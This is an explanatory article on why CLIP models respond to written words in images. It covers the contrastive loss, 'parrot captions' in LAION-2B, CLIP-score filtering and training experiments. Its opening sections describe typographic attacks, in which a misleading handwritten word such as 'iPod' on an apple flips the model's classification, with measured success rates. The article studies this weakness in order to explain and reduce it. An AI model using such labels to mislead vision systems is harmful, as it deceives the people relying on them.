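# Why CLIP reads text in images, and how written words can be separated from what a picture shows

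## How CLIP works, and how a written label can mislead it

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks, one for images and one for text, that OpenAI announced in January 2021. OpenAI trained them on captioned pictures from the web to turn a picture and its caption into similar lists of numbers. A user can sort photographs into any set of classes by typing the class names, with no further training. Engineers have also built CLIP's image network into search tools, image generators and chatbots that accept pictures.

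CLIP responds to words visible in a picture, although nobody set out to teach it to. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) credits Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, with first noticing that it was learning to read. After the team found that CLIP was using text to classify images, Radford proposed using text to attack the model.

In the best-known demonstration, CLIP correctly classified a photograph of a Granny Smith apple. The researchers then stuck a piece of paper with the word "iPod" on the apple, and CLIP classified the new photograph as "iPod" with near certainty. (Some later papers, including Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau's *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP* (2022), give the word as "iPad".) This is called a typographic attack, in which someone adds a misleading word to an image and the model identifies the word instead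 of the object. *Multimodal neurons*, the OpenAI blog post that accompanied the paper, noted that the attack needs only pen and paper.

To test the attack on more than one apple, Goh and colleagues automated it. They took 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection sorted into 1,000 classes, and had software write the attack text at the same eight positions on each. An attack succeeded if the target class became CLIP's most likely answer, and they did not count images that CLIP had already put in that class. Without added text, CLIP classified 74.2% of the images correctly. Adding the word "trash" made it classify 95.4% of the counted images as "waste container". The success rate was 62.2% for "shark" (target "great white shark"), 46.5% for "meow" ("Siamese cat") and 36.4% for three dollar signs ("piggy bank"). The writing altered between 7% and 8.5% of the pixels on average.

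The team picked these words by hand, looking for neurons that respond strongly to particular text and searching the ImageNet class names for short ones that worked well as attacks. The percentages therefore give an idea of how much a carefully chosen word can mislead CLIP, but they are a poor guide to the effect of an arbitrary word. When Materzyńska and colleagues wrote random English words and nonsense strings on ImageNet photographs, the share that CLIP classified correctly still fell from 56.7% to 33.0%, although most of the text had nothing to do with the available classes.

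Neither "meow" nor a row of dollar signs is the name of a class. Goh and colleagues traced such cases to what they call multimodal neurons, single units that respond to a photograph of a thing, a drawing of it and its written name.

In *Reading Isn't Believing*, Noever and Noever (2021) labelled an apple "bee", and CLIP identified it as a bee with more than 98% confidence. They summed up CLIP's behaviour as "read first, look later", but that claim is stronger than their own examples support. Writing a small "bike" over a picture of a Model T car lowered CLIP's confidence without changing its answer, and CLIP still identified a spider with words written in its web as a garden spider, with 81% confidence. These are single images, so they show that the size and placement of text can matter but not how much.

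Written labels can also help CLIP. In the blog post *Pixels still beat text*, Stanislav Fort pasted correct handwritten labels onto the test images of CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and accuracy rose from 87.37% to 100%.

Newer models still have the weakness. *SCAM* (2025) is a benchmark of photographs containing real misleading labels, along with versions with the labels removed and versions with words added by software. The software-added words misled models as effectively as the real ones, which is somewhat reassuring for experiments that rely on added words. According to *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a paper on attacks against household robots, the SCAM evaluation covered 99 models, and their accuracy fell by an average of 26%.

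### Two encoders and a contrastive loss

CLIP's image encoder turns a picture into a vector, and its text encoder turns a caption into a vector of the same length (512 numbers in one of the smaller versions). These vectors are the embeddings. To compare an image embedding $u$ with a text embedding $v$, CLIP takes the cosine of the angle between them:

$$s(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

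This number is the CLIP score. It can range from −1 to 1, and it depends on the directions of the two vectors but not their lengths.

Training consists of making the score high for pairs that belong together and low for pairs that do not. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, the paper that introduced CLIP, used 400 million image–caption pairs from the web and processed them in batches of 32,768. In a batch of $N$ pairs there are $N^2$ ways to put an image next to a caption, and only $N$ of them are right. Write $s_{ij}$ for the score of image $i$ with caption $j$. The loss, which training tries to make small, is

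$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

The first fraction is the probability of picking the right caption for image $i$ out of all the captions in the batch. The second is the probability of picking the right image for caption $i$. The loss is called symmetric because it covers both directions, and contrastive because a pair's score only matters relative to the other pairs in its batch. For example, a score of 0.3 is good if the wrong captions get 0.1 and bad if they get 0.35.

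The temperature $\tau$ controls how much a small difference in score counts. When it is low, a caption that scores slightly higher than the others takes nearly all of the probability. Radford and colleagues let the model learn $\tau$ during training, starting from 0.07, and kept it from falling below 0.01.

CLIP can lower this loss by using any clue in the picture that helps single out its caption from some thirty thousand others, whether or not the clue comes from an object. The clue might be the shape of an apple, the style of a drawing or the face of a politician. If captions often contain words printed in their images, those words are very good clues, because few other captions in the batch will share them.

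### Zero-shot classification

To use CLIP as a classifier, one writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a piano", and computes the score of the image with each caption. Dividing the scores by the temperature and normalizing them, exactly as in the loss, gives probabilities:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{s_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

CLIP's answer is the class with the highest probability. The procedure is called zero-shot because it uses no labelled examples of the task. Fort used it to get the 87.37% accuracy on CIFAR-10 that he first reported in *Adversarial examples for the OpenAI CLIP in its zero-shot classification regime*.

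Here is an example with three classes and a temperature of 0.01. The scores are made up but realistic in size.

| Caption | Score, plain apple | Probability | Score, apple with label | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a photo of a Granny Smith | 0.27 | 99.7% | 0.26 | 1.8% |
| a photo of an iPod | 0.21 | 0.2% | 0.30 | 98.2% |
| a photo of a piano | 0.17 | under 0.1% | 0.17 | under 0.1% |

For the plain apple, the Granny Smith caption scores 0.06 higher than the iPod caption. Dividing this difference by 0.01 gives 6, and $e^{6}$ is about 400, so the odds are about 400 to 1 in favor of Granny Smith. With the label, the iPod caption scores 0.04 higher, and the odds are about 55 to 1 in favor of iPod.

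The apple caption's score has hardly changed. Its probability collapsed because another caption scored higher and the low temperature magnified the difference. So a near-certain "iPod" does not imply that the embedding has lost the apple. The embedding could well represent both the fruit and the word, with the word weighted slightly more.

The picture does contain the word "iPod", and a caption for it on the web might mention an iPod. An accurate description would be something like "an apple with a note that says iPod", but that isn't on the list, and CLIP has to pick a label from the list in zero-shot classification. The experiment shows that the written word can contribute more to the comparison than the object does, but it seems too strong to say that CLIP mistakes the apple for a music player.

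The ImageNet figures above suggest that the choice of captions does not explain the whole problem. The four success rates that Goh and colleagues give for "trash", "shark", "meow" and the dollar signs come from a linear probe, not from zero-shot classification. A linear probe is a simple classifier, which the researchers trained on the image network's output with ImageNet's own labels. Because the probe uses no captions, the influence of the text must already be present in what the image encoder produces.

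### Inside the image encoder

CLIP models use one of two kinds of image encoder. Goh and colleagues studied a ResNet, an older design that passes small filters over the picture. Materzyńska and colleagues got their 33.0% with a vision transformer, or ViT, so both designs have the weakness. Much of the later work on where in the encoder CLIP reads text uses vision transformers, whose parts are easier to tell apart.

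A vision transformer first cuts the picture into square patches. In ViT-B/32, the picture is 224 pixels wide and high and each patch is 32 pixels across, which makes 7 × 7 = 49 patches. The network turns each patch into a vector, called a patch token, and adds information about the patch's position. It also adds one extra vector, called the class token, that doesn't represent any patch. The class token starts out the same for every picture and gathers information as it passes through the network. At the end, the network converts only the class token into the image embedding.

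In between are the layers, twelve of them in ViT-B/32. Each layer has two blocks.

The attention block moves information between tokens. In this model, each layer's block has twelve attention heads that work in parallel, for a total of 144. For a given token, a head assigns every token in the picture a positive weight, and the weights add up to 1. The head applies a linear transformation to the tokens' contents, which determines what part of them it copies, and then averages the results using these weights. If a head puts most of the weight for the class token on patches with lettering, it copies some information about the lettering into the class token.

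The multilayer perceptron (MLP) block is a small feed-forward network that processes each token separately. It can transform the information already in a token but can't add information from other tokens.

Both blocks add their output to the token and leave what was there in place. Each token is thus a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream. Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, write down these additions for the class token one layer at a time. Collecting them over all $L$ layers, and leaving out some rescaling steps, gives

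$$h_{\text{final}}=h_{0}+\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left(\sum_{i}\text{head}_{\ell,i}+\text{MLP}_{\ell}\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the class token at the start and the other terms are what the heads and MLP blocks have added to it.

The letters of "iPod" on the apple occupy a few patches, while the embedding comes from the class token. MLP blocks cannot move information from those patches to the class token, so any effect the letters have on CLIP's answer must pass through attention heads. Each head's contribution is a separate term in the sum, so a researcher can set that term to zero and run the rest of the network as before to see what changes. This does more than subtract the term from the final sum, because later layers take the altered sum as input and respond to it differently.

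### OpenAI's models and OpenCLIP

OpenAI published CLIP's code and the weights of its trained models, so anyone can test them on labelled apples or examine how they work inside. It never released the 400 million training pairs, and outsiders know only general facts about them. According to Goh and colleagues, for instance, OpenAI collected the data in 2019 and filtered it to be English.

This makes it hard to say why the models behave as they do. One test would be to count how often captions repeat words from their images, remove those pairs, retrain the models and see whether they still read text. Nobody outside OpenAI can run this test on OpenAI's data.

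Researchers can get around this by using OpenCLIP, a family of openly trained models of the same design. Many of them were trained on LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion English image–caption pairs from the web. Researchers can inspect and filter this collection and train new models on parts of it, so most of the evidence about causes comes from LAION. Applying that evidence to OpenAI's own models requires assuming that two large collections of English web captions are similar in the relevant respect. This is plausible, since the same attacks work on both kinds of model, but no one can check it directly.

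### Why CLIP reads, and whether the reading can come out

CLIP read the label on the apple even though it was not explicitly trained to read. Materzyńska and colleagues suggest that text on products, signs and labels often appears next to the thing it names, so the network learns to confuse the two. A slightly different possibility is that CLIP learns to read because its loss function rewards matching images to captions, and a printed word helps most when the caption repeats it. Captions that repeat printed words are now called "parrot captions". Both explanations could be true, but they imply different changes to the training data.

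The other question is whether CLIP's ability to read can be separated from its ability to recognize objects. If some components, or some directions in the embedding, deal with written words and little else, it should be possible to remove them and keep a model that still recognizes apples. If CLIP uses the same components for the word "apple" and the fruit, removing one ability will damage the other. Materzyńska and colleagues found signs of both. The image encoder matches a picture of the word "playground" with photographs of playgrounds more often than chance, which suggests that it represents the word and the place in overlapping ways. But it can also match images of nonsense strings to the right spelling, which suggests that some of its reading is separate from object recognition, since those strings don't name any object.

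## Web captions that repeat the words in the image

The captions in LAION-2B come from alt text, a short description that a web page's author can attach to an image. Screen readers can read it aloud to blind users, and search engines can use it to index an image without analysing it. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *LAION-5B*, collected these descriptions from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. LAION-2B is the English part of their dataset.

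People who write alt text often have good reason to repeat the words in a picture. *Images of text*, guidance from the web standards organization W3C, requires the alt text for an image of text to contain the same text. One caption in LAION-2B does this and begins "Text reads: how to create healthy habits for swim parents". More often, the author is probably naming a product whose name is printed on it, as in "Everton Mints 150g Jar". These captions are accurate, so a dataset builder who looks for wrong or sloppy captions won't find them.

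### Counting the shared words

In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) searched LAION-2B and counted parrot captions, which they defined as captions that share at least one word with the text visible in the image.

They first sorted the images into 4,000 clusters of similar pictures, using embeddings from CLIP's ViT-B/32 model. To save memory, they shortened each embedding from 512 numbers to 256 and worked out the clusters on a smaller collection, LAION-400M, before assigning the two billion images to them. Every cluster contained some images with text, so text wasn't confined to a few kinds of picture. To display the results, they merged the clusters into 100 groups.

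Next, they ran all the images through DeepSolo, a text-spotting model that outlines and transcribes each piece of text in a picture. It had trouble with images containing more than 100 separate words, but these made up only about 2% of the dataset.

The last step was to compare the transcribed words with the caption. If $C$ is the set of different words in the caption and $O$ is the set of words that DeepSolo found, the co-embedded text rate is

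$$\text{CoTR}=\frac{|C\cap O|}{|C|}$$

For example, the caption "Be Mine Wall Clock" has a CoTR of 50% because two of its four words, "Be Mine", appear in the image. "Byron Wheelstand Contest 2017" has a CoTR of 100% because all four words appear. Lin and colleagues describe the measure as an "IoU" (intersection over union), but their algorithm divides by the number of caption words, not by the union of caption and image words, so extra text in the image never lowers the rate.

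This method counts words like "the" and "of", which a caption and a book cover could easily share by accident, and it misses a word if DeepSolo gets a single letter wrong. To allow for misread letters, Lin and colleagues also calculated a fuzzy rate using the Levenshtein distance, which is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one word into another. Fuzzy matching recovers misread words but can also match different words with similar spellings.

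Of 1.99 billion images, 1.08 billion (54.6%) contained text. The average CoTR was 15.4% with exact matching and 30.5% with fuzzy matching over the whole dataset, and 28.2% and 55.8% among images with text. Multiplying 28.2% by 54.6% gives almost exactly 15.4%, so these seem to be averages over captions, in which a four-word caption counts as much as a forty-word one. The share of all words in LAION-2B's captions that appear in the images may therefore differ from 15.4%, although it may well be close.

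About 664 million images had a parrot caption, which is 61% of the images with text and 33% of the whole dataset. The introduction to the 2023 preprint gives the 61% figure as "over 90%", which contradicts the preprint's own counts. Lin and colleagues changed it to "over 60%" in the version published at ECCV 2024, a computer vision conference. Both versions also make the much-simplified headline claim that around 30% of caption words appear in the image. This fits the exact rate for images with text or the fuzzy rate for all images, but it is about twice the exact rate for all images.

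A small independent check gave a similar result. According to Lin and colleagues, Maini and colleagues had examined 500 LAION pairs by hand and found that the text in the image was closely related to the caption in about 40% of them.

Most parrot captions repeat only a few words from their images, though many transcribe the text almost completely. Larger text was more likely to appear in the caption. In the clusters where text was most common, the image-caption pairs with the highest CLIP scores included posters, book covers, advertisements and presentation slides.

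### Two other datasets

The preprint also gives figures for two other collections. Conceptual 12M (CC12M) consists of pairs of web images and alt text, which its makers selected using fixed rules and no CLIP model. Multimodal C4 (MMC4) consists of web documents with images placed among the sentences, and its makers used CLIP embeddings to match the images with text.

| | LAION-2B | CC12M | MMC4 |
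|---|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 1,985 million | 9.2 million | 527 million |
| Images with text | 54.6% | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Average CoTR, exact matching, all images | 15.4% | 6.2% | 2.9% |

CC12M has fewer images with text, but this explains only part of its lower CoTR. If we look only at images with text, the exact rate is about 16% or 17% in CC12M, compared with 28.2% in LAION-2B. (The uncertainty is there because Lin and colleagues appear to have swapped two rows in their CC12M statistics. With 16.75% as the rate for images with text, the numbers multiply out correctly.)

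Half of MMC4's images contain writing, about the same share as in LAION-2B, but the passages that accompany them are much longer than LAION's captions. CoTR divides by the number of words in the caption, so a long passage can repeat every word in an image and still have a low rate. MMC4's low rate therefore doesn't imply that its images are less related to the text around them.

### Why the loss rewards reading

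Parrot captions matter because of the way CLIP's loss works. Suppose that a batch contains four pairs, one of which is the jar of mints and its caption. The temperature is again 0.01. The jar's own caption has a score of $s$, and the other three captions each score 0.28 with it. The loss for picking the right caption is then

$$\ell(s)=\log\left(1+3\,e^{(0.28-s)/0.01}\right)$$

Suppose the image encoder recognizes a glass jar of sweets but cannot read, and the right caption scores 0.30. Once the encoder learns to read "Everton Mints", the score rises to 0.34. These scores are invented, but the change is about the size of those Lin and colleagues measured.

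| | Score of the right caption | Probability of the right caption | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without reading | 0.30 | 71.1% | 0.341 |
| With reading | 0.34 | 99.3% | 0.007 |

Raising one score by 0.04 has removed nearly all of the loss. By symmetry, the same is true of picking the right image for the caption, if the other three images also score 0.28.

Reading the word lowers the loss this much only if the other captions' scores stay the same. If the word on the jar were "sale" and all four captions contained "sale", reading it might raise all four scores by 0.04, and the loss would still be 0.341. Other captions rarely contain the same brand name or book title. Real batches also have far more than four captions. With 32,767 other captions scoring 0.28, the loss would fall by about 4 instead of 0.33. That overstates the gain, since most unrelated captions score below 0.28.

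Reading also affects what else CLIP learns from the picture. Differentiating the loss gives

$$\frac{d\ell}{ds}=-\frac{1-p}{0.01}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the right caption. The size of this slope falls from about 29 to 0.74, so once CLIP can read the label there is roughly forty times less pressure to improve the pair's score by other means, such as recognizing the shape of the jar. This is the sense in which Lin and colleagues call parrot captions a shortcut. It only applies to pairs where reading is enough, however. About two thirds of LAION-2B's captions share no word with the text in their images, going by exact matches, and CLIP has to learn something else to match those.

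Park, Chun and colleagues (2025) found in *Emergence of Text Readability in Vision Language Models* that CLIP models learn to read text in images rather late in training. They trained the models on DataComp-1B, a collection of 1.4 billion web pairs, and tested them at 32 points during training. In the test, a model had to match each of 3,000 images to the caption written in it. Accuracy on ImageNet improved gradually from the start, but the ability to read appeared abruptly after about 200 million training samples, whether the whole run was 256 million or 1.28 billion samples long.

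Park and colleagues suggest that contrastive training may favor general visual content first and letters later. This fits the curves but doesn't explain much. Alternatively, reading may be of little use until a model can do it fairly well, whereas even a crude idea of what a jar looks like rules out most captions. In either case, the fact that the loss rewards reading doesn't determine when a model learns to read.

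### Choosing training data with CLIP scores

LAION-2B is a filtered sample of the web. After collecting the images and alt text, Schuhmann and colleagues computed a CLIP score for each pair with OpenAI's ViT-B/32 and discarded every English pair that scored below 0.28. For other languages, they used a multilingual version of CLIP and a threshold of 0.26. Across all languages, this step removed around 90% of the 50 billion images they started with.

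The filter was meant to remove captions unrelated to their images, but OpenAI's CLIP, which scored the captions, already responded to text in images. If repeating the words in an image raises a caption's score, the filter will keep these parrot captions more often than equally accurate captions that describe the picture in other words.

To find out how much the text contributes to the scores, Lin and colleagues removed it with inpainting, in which software fills an area of a picture with colors from its surroundings. They then recomputed the scores with the same ViT-B/32 model. In one version they painted out all the text, and in another only the words that the caption repeated. As a control, they painted out areas with the shapes and positions of text from other, randomly chosen images.

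| Images | Average CLIP score |
|---|---|
| Without text | 0.322 |
| With text, unaltered | 0.336 |
| All text painted out | 0.297 |
| Random areas painted out instead | 0.326 |
| Only the repeated words painted out | 0.299 |
| Random areas painted out instead | 0.334 |

Every pair in LAION-2B was included because its original image scored at least 0.28, so almost any change to the images is likely to lower the average score. Painting out random areas, as a control, lowered it by 0.010, while painting out the text lowered it by 0.038. The difference of nearly 0.029 is a better estimate of what the text adds. For the repeated words alone, the difference from the control is larger, at 0.035. CLIP therefore seems to give higher scores because the text matches the caption, not because the image contains writing.

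The control is imperfect because text often sits on the object the caption describes. Painting out the label on a jar of mints also removes part of the jar, while a random area may fall on the background. Some of the 0.029 could come from this damage, but the damage seems unlikely to explain the whole difference, especially since small pieces of text could also change the score a lot.

The filter's threshold was 0.28. Pairs with text scored 0.056 above it on average, but only 0.017 above it once the text was removed, so many of them would probably have failed without their text. Other images scored higher after Lin and colleagues removed the writing, because writing unrelated to the caption can lower the score. In their preprint, they give the examples of a watermark and the name "EMILY" on a bag.

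OpenAI's CLIP reads text in images, so LAION's filter, which uses CLIP, keeps many captions that repeat that text. The OpenCLIP models trained on LAION then have many examples from which to learn to read. Using one of these models to filter the next dataset can repeat the cycle.

The comparison with CC12M suggests that the filter increased the share of parrot captions, because CC12M's makers didn't use CLIP and its captions repeat text much less often. Removing all text from CC12M's images also lowered the dataset's average score by only 0.011, from 0.302 to 0.291, compared with about 0.021 for LAION-2B when images without text are included. But CC12M's makers used their own cleaning rules, which could have removed parrot captions for unrelated reasons. A direct test would compare the share of parrot captions before and after the filter, but Lin and colleagues measured only the pairs that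 passed it.

To test the later part of the loop, they gave the models images of single words on a blank background. The average score between an image and the word it showed was 0.317 for OpenAI's CLIP and 0.368 for an OpenCLIP model trained on LAION-2B. We would expect the loop to raise OpenCLIP's score, but OpenCLIP also had five times as many training pairs, and scores from two separately trained models may not be comparable.

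CLIP must have learned to read without this filter, because OpenAI had no earlier CLIP model to filter its data with. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* describes the pairs as "unfiltered and uncurated", although OpenAI did choose them by searching for captions that contained any of 500,000 words and phrases. According to the same paper, digitally rendered text was common in this data. Lin and colleagues also tested a model trained on 1.28 billion unfiltered web pairs from DataComp, and its average score on the single-word images was 0.338, between those of the other two models. So the web seems to contain enough repeated text to teach a model to read, and filtering with CLIP probably adds to the effect.

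OpenAI's paper includes another sign that CLIP learns to read the kinds of text in its training data. CLIP did well on digitally rendered sentences but recognized only 88% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, an easy test on which a simple classifier working on raw pixels did better. The researchers searched the training data and found almost no images that looked like MNIST digits.

### Labels next to the things they name

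A year before the work on parrot captions, Materzyńska and colleagues proposed the other explanation, that labels often appear next to the things they name. They present this as a hypothesis and illustrate it with photographs, but don't count how often labels appear this way.

The two explanations are easy to confuse because they often apply to the same picture. In the picture of the jar of mints, the label is next to the mints and the caption repeats the label. To distinguish them, we need pictures where only one explanation applies.

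A photograph of a wine bottle labelled "Shiraz" might have the caption "a glass of red wine on a table". The caption describes the wine but doesn't repeat the word on the label, so the CoTR is zero. After training on many such photographs, CLIP could come to treat the letters as a visual sign of wine, like the shape of the bottle, without having to recognize which word they spell.

The caption "Flute is my super power Tote Bag" does occur in LAION-2B, and its first five words appear in the image. Matching them is much closer to what we normally mean by reading, because CLIP has to connect the printed letters with the word "flute" in the caption, whether or not the picture also contains a flute.

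CLIP can match nonsense strings with their spelling, which fits the second kind of learning better because a nonsense string has no object to appear next to. The finding that CLIP matches a picture of the word "playground" with photographs of playgrounds seems more ambiguous. It could support Materzyńska and colleagues, but parrot captions could also produce it indirectly. If they teach CLIP to place the written word near the caption "playground", and ordinary captions teach it to place photographs of playgrounds near that caption too, the written word and the photographs will end up fairly near each other.

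Park and colleagues measured both kinds of match. Given an image of written text, their smaller model picked the right caption more than 70% of the time, but it picked the right AI-generated picture of the scene the caption describes only about 10% of the time. A larger model reached about 20% on the pictures. These figures are all far above chance, which is 1 in 3,000, and they suggest that written words are linked much more strongly to captions than to scenes. One would expect this if the second link is a by-product of the first, but the result isn't decisive. CLIP's loss compares images only with captions, so matches between two images might be poor under either explanation. The test also used whole sentences, which are not much like a label on a bottle.

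The counts from LAION-2B can't settle the matter either, because Lin and colleagues recorded whether the caption repeats the text in the image, but not whether the object it names is in the picture. Some of their 664 million parrot captions surely belong to pictures like the jar of mints, where both explanations apply.

The explanations lead to different remedies. If repeated words in captions are the main cause, it should be enough to remove or rewrite the parrot captions, and the "Shiraz" photograph can stay. If the main cause is that labels appear next to things, changing the captions won't help much, and one would have to remove the writing from the images or drop those images. One could test this with LAION's data by training one model on images whose text the captions repeat and another on an equal number of images whose text the captions leave out. If parrot captions are the cause,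 the second model should be much worse at reading.

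## Training experiments that test whether captions are the cause

In a similar experiment, Lin and colleagues trained small CLIP models from scratch on different subsets of LAION-2B, then tested how well each model recognized objects and read text. Some subsets contained only images without text, and others contained only images whose captions repeated the text in them.

They sorted the pairs into subsets by whether DeepSolo had found text in the image, by CoTR, and by how much the CLIP score fell after they painted out the text. Each subset had either 3 million or 12 million pairs, compared with the 400 million OpenAI used to train CLIP. They trained a ResNet (RN50) and a vision transformer (ViT-B) on each subset, with the same settings for all subsets of the same size.

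### Measuring reading with drawn words

Lin and colleagues measured reading by drawing a single word on a blank background and computing the cosine similarity between the picture's embedding and the word's text embedding. They did this for the 400,000 most frequent words in LAION-2B's captions, drawing each in four combinations of black, white and grey, and averaged the results. The picture contains no object, so the model can match it to the word only by using the letters.

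The drawn-word score is limited because it doesn't compare the right caption with wrong ones. A CLIP score is only meaningful relative to the scores of other captions, so two models that read equally well can have quite different averages. Park and colleagues avoid this problem by making the model pick the right caption out of 3,000. The drawn-word score is most useful for comparing models with the same design and training settings, and even then it is rough.

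### What parrot captions do to object recognition

This table gives zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, where guessing would get 0.1%.

| Training subset | RN50, 3 million | ViT-B, 3 million | RN50, 12 million | ViT-B, 12 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 20.4% | 13.1% | 36.0% | 31.4% |
| Images without text | 22.8% | 16.2% | 40.9% | 37.0% |
| Only images with text | 7.1% | 5.2% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
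| Images with text, CoTR of 0% | 19.3% | 13.2% | 34.9% | 30.2% |
| Images with text, CoTR of at least 30% | 3.1% | 2.9% | 5.5% | 5.9% |
| Images with text, CoTR of 100% | 1.2% | 1.3% | 1.7% | 2.1% |

Leaving out all images with text improved the model, and training only on images with text made it much worse. These results alone don't show that captions are the cause, since images with text might just be worse training data. Book covers and slides, for example, show few of the animals and tools in ImageNet's categories.

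In the fourth row, which is the important control, every image contains text, but the caption shares no word with that text, at least by exact matching. The RN50 model trained on 3 million of these pairs reached 19.3%, nearly as good as the 20.4% from random pairs, whereas the model whose captions consisted entirely of words in the image reached 1.2%. So text in the images does little harm if the captions don't repeat it.

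The 1.2% accuracy may only mean that these captions contain little information about objects. A caption like "Byron Wheelstand Contest 2017" describes nothing in the picture besides the lettering, so even millions of such captions would be unlikely to teach a model what a spaniel looks like, whether or not it learned to read. Lin and colleagues make a stronger claim, that parrot captions offer a shortcut which keeps CLIP from learning what else the pictures show.

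We can roughly check the stronger claim using their numbers. About 39% of LAION-2B's images with text have a CoTR of zero, so the text-only subset of 12 million should contain roughly 4.7 million such pairs. RN50 reached 19.3% accuracy when trained on just three million such pairs. If the parrot captions were merely useless, RN50 should have done at least as well on the text-only subset, but it reached only 12.9%. The parrot captions seem to have made the other pairs less effective. However, the two accuracies were much closer for ViT-B (12.9% and 13.2%), and the batch size also differed between the two scales (8,192 pairs instead of 4,096), so this evidence is suggestive at best.

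The subsets also differ in ways other than CoTR. The unrepeated text in the control subset may often be a watermark or a sign in the background, while captions that repeat all the text in an image are more likely to accompany posters or book covers. Captions were also shorter at high CoTR. A cleaner experiment would use the same images for both subsets and rewrite the captions to include or omit the printed words.

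ImageNet probably exaggerates the damage because it consists of photographs of objects. Averaged over Lin and colleagues' 38 classification and retrieval tasks, the RN50 model trained on 12 million pairs scored 35.4% with random pairs and 21.8% with text-only images. They also repeated the first three rows of the experiment on CC12M, where captions repeat the text in images much less often. With 3 million pairs from that dataset, RN50 scored 20.5% with random pairs and 16.1% with text-only images. This loss is much smaller than the loss on LAION-2B, as one would expect if the repetition caused most of the harm.

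### Higher CLIP scores, worse models

For the last set of subsets, Lin and colleagues scored each pair with OpenAI's CLIP model before and after painting out text, and grouped the pairs by how much the score fell. They did this once with all the text in the image painted out and once with only the words that the caption repeats. The results below are for RN50 trained on 3 million pairs, and the mean scores are for the unaltered images.

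| Fall in CLIP score | Mean score, all text painted out | ImageNet accuracy | Mean score, repeated words painted out | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0 (the score rises) | 0.319 | 18.1% | 0.326 | 12.5% |
| At least 0 | 0.339 | 12.6% | 0.345 | 6.2% |
| At least 0.1 | 0.351 | 4.1% | 0.354 | 1.4% |
| At least 0.2 | 0.360 | 1.7% | 0.364 | 0.8% |
| At least 0.3 | 0.376 | 0.9% | 0.380 | 0.5% |

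As the mean CLIP score rises, the trained model gets worse. This is awkward for anyone who selects training data by CLIP score, because the pairs that look best by that measure include some of the least useful ones. (The preprint's appendix repeats the experiment with 12 million pairs. The results for all text show the same pattern, but those for repeated words are identical to the 3-million figures in every digit, which looks like a copying mistake.)

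These subsets contain pairs that score highly because of text in the images, but a high CLIP score could still indicate an accurate caption when an image has no text. Lin and colleagues themselves required a score above 0.3 when they assembled a text-free collection of 100 million pairs for a later model.

### Did the models learn to read?

Poor object recognition is a side effect. There is less evidence for the causal claim that parrot captions teach CLIP to read.

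Models trained on text-only images had higher drawn-word scores than those trained on random pairs or text-free images. In the CC12M version of the experiment, RN50 scored 0.220 with text-only images, 0.186 with random pairs and 0.121 with text-free images. ViT-B scored lower in each case, at 0.148, 0.127 and 0.096. The ResNet trained on images with almost no text scored about the same as the vision transformer trained on random pairs, which is a good reason not to compare these scores across model designs.

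Lin and colleagues also tested the models on two sets of one million real image-caption pairs from LAION-2B. In one set, the images had no text. In the other, the pairs' scores depended heavily on words that appeared in both the image and the caption. Models trained with more parrot captions gave lower scores to the pairs without text and higher scores to the pairs with repeated words. Models that read better also did better on the handwritten digits of MNIST.

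These comparisons show that a CLIP model can learn to read from this data. Showing that the repetition is responsible requires comparing repeated text with unrepeated text. If repetition causes reading, more of it should produce better reading, but the drawn-word scores did not increase with CoTR. Lin and colleagues suggest that the shorter captions at high CoTR may explain this.

This is plausible because CoTR is a proportion. A one-word caption that repeats one printed word has a CoTR of 100%, while a ten-word caption that repeats five has a CoTR of 50% but gives the model five words to learn from. The scores might also level off because a pair changes the model little during training once the model can read its label.

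The subsets chosen by the fall in CLIP score produced stronger reading than those chosen by CoTR. Choosing by the fall in score selects text that OpenAI's CLIP can already read, which is presumably large, clear or distinctive enough to learn from. Lin and colleagues also trained BLIP, a model that can answer questions and write captions, on the 3-million-pair subsets. The version trained on images whose text was not repeated in the captions answered questions about text almost as badly as the version trained on text-free images. This favors the explanation that CLIP learns to read from captions that repeat the text in the image over Materzyńska and colleagues' proposal that it learns from labels next to the things they name. But BLIP has training objectives that CLIP lacks, and the unrepeated text may have been smaller or harder to read.

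### OpenAI's CLIP and OpenCLIP

OpenCLIP averaged 0.368 on the drawn-word test and OpenAI's CLIP averaged 0.317, both with the ViT-B/32 design. Lin and colleagues conclude that OpenCLIP is more biased towards text. But OpenCLIP's training set was also larger, and nobody outside OpenAI can check whether OpenAI's captions repeat text less often.

Both models gave higher scores to words that LAION-2B's captions repeat from their images than to caption words in general. This seems to support the claim that captions are the cause, but OpenAI's CLIP wasn't trained on LAION-2B. For that model, the causation could run the other way, because LAION's filter probably favored pairs with words that the model reads well.

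A model with a higher drawn-word score isn't necessarily easier to fool. *SCAM* tested models on photographs of an object next to a sticky note with an unrelated word, making them choose between the object and the word. OpenAI's ViT-L-14 chose the object 40.1% of the time, while the LAION-2B model of the same design chose it 62.5% of the time. Going by the drawn-word scores, the LAION-2B model should have been fooled more often. But the drawn-word test has no object to compete with the word, so OpenCLIP might respond more strongly to words and still do better on labelled photographs if it also responds more strongly to objects.

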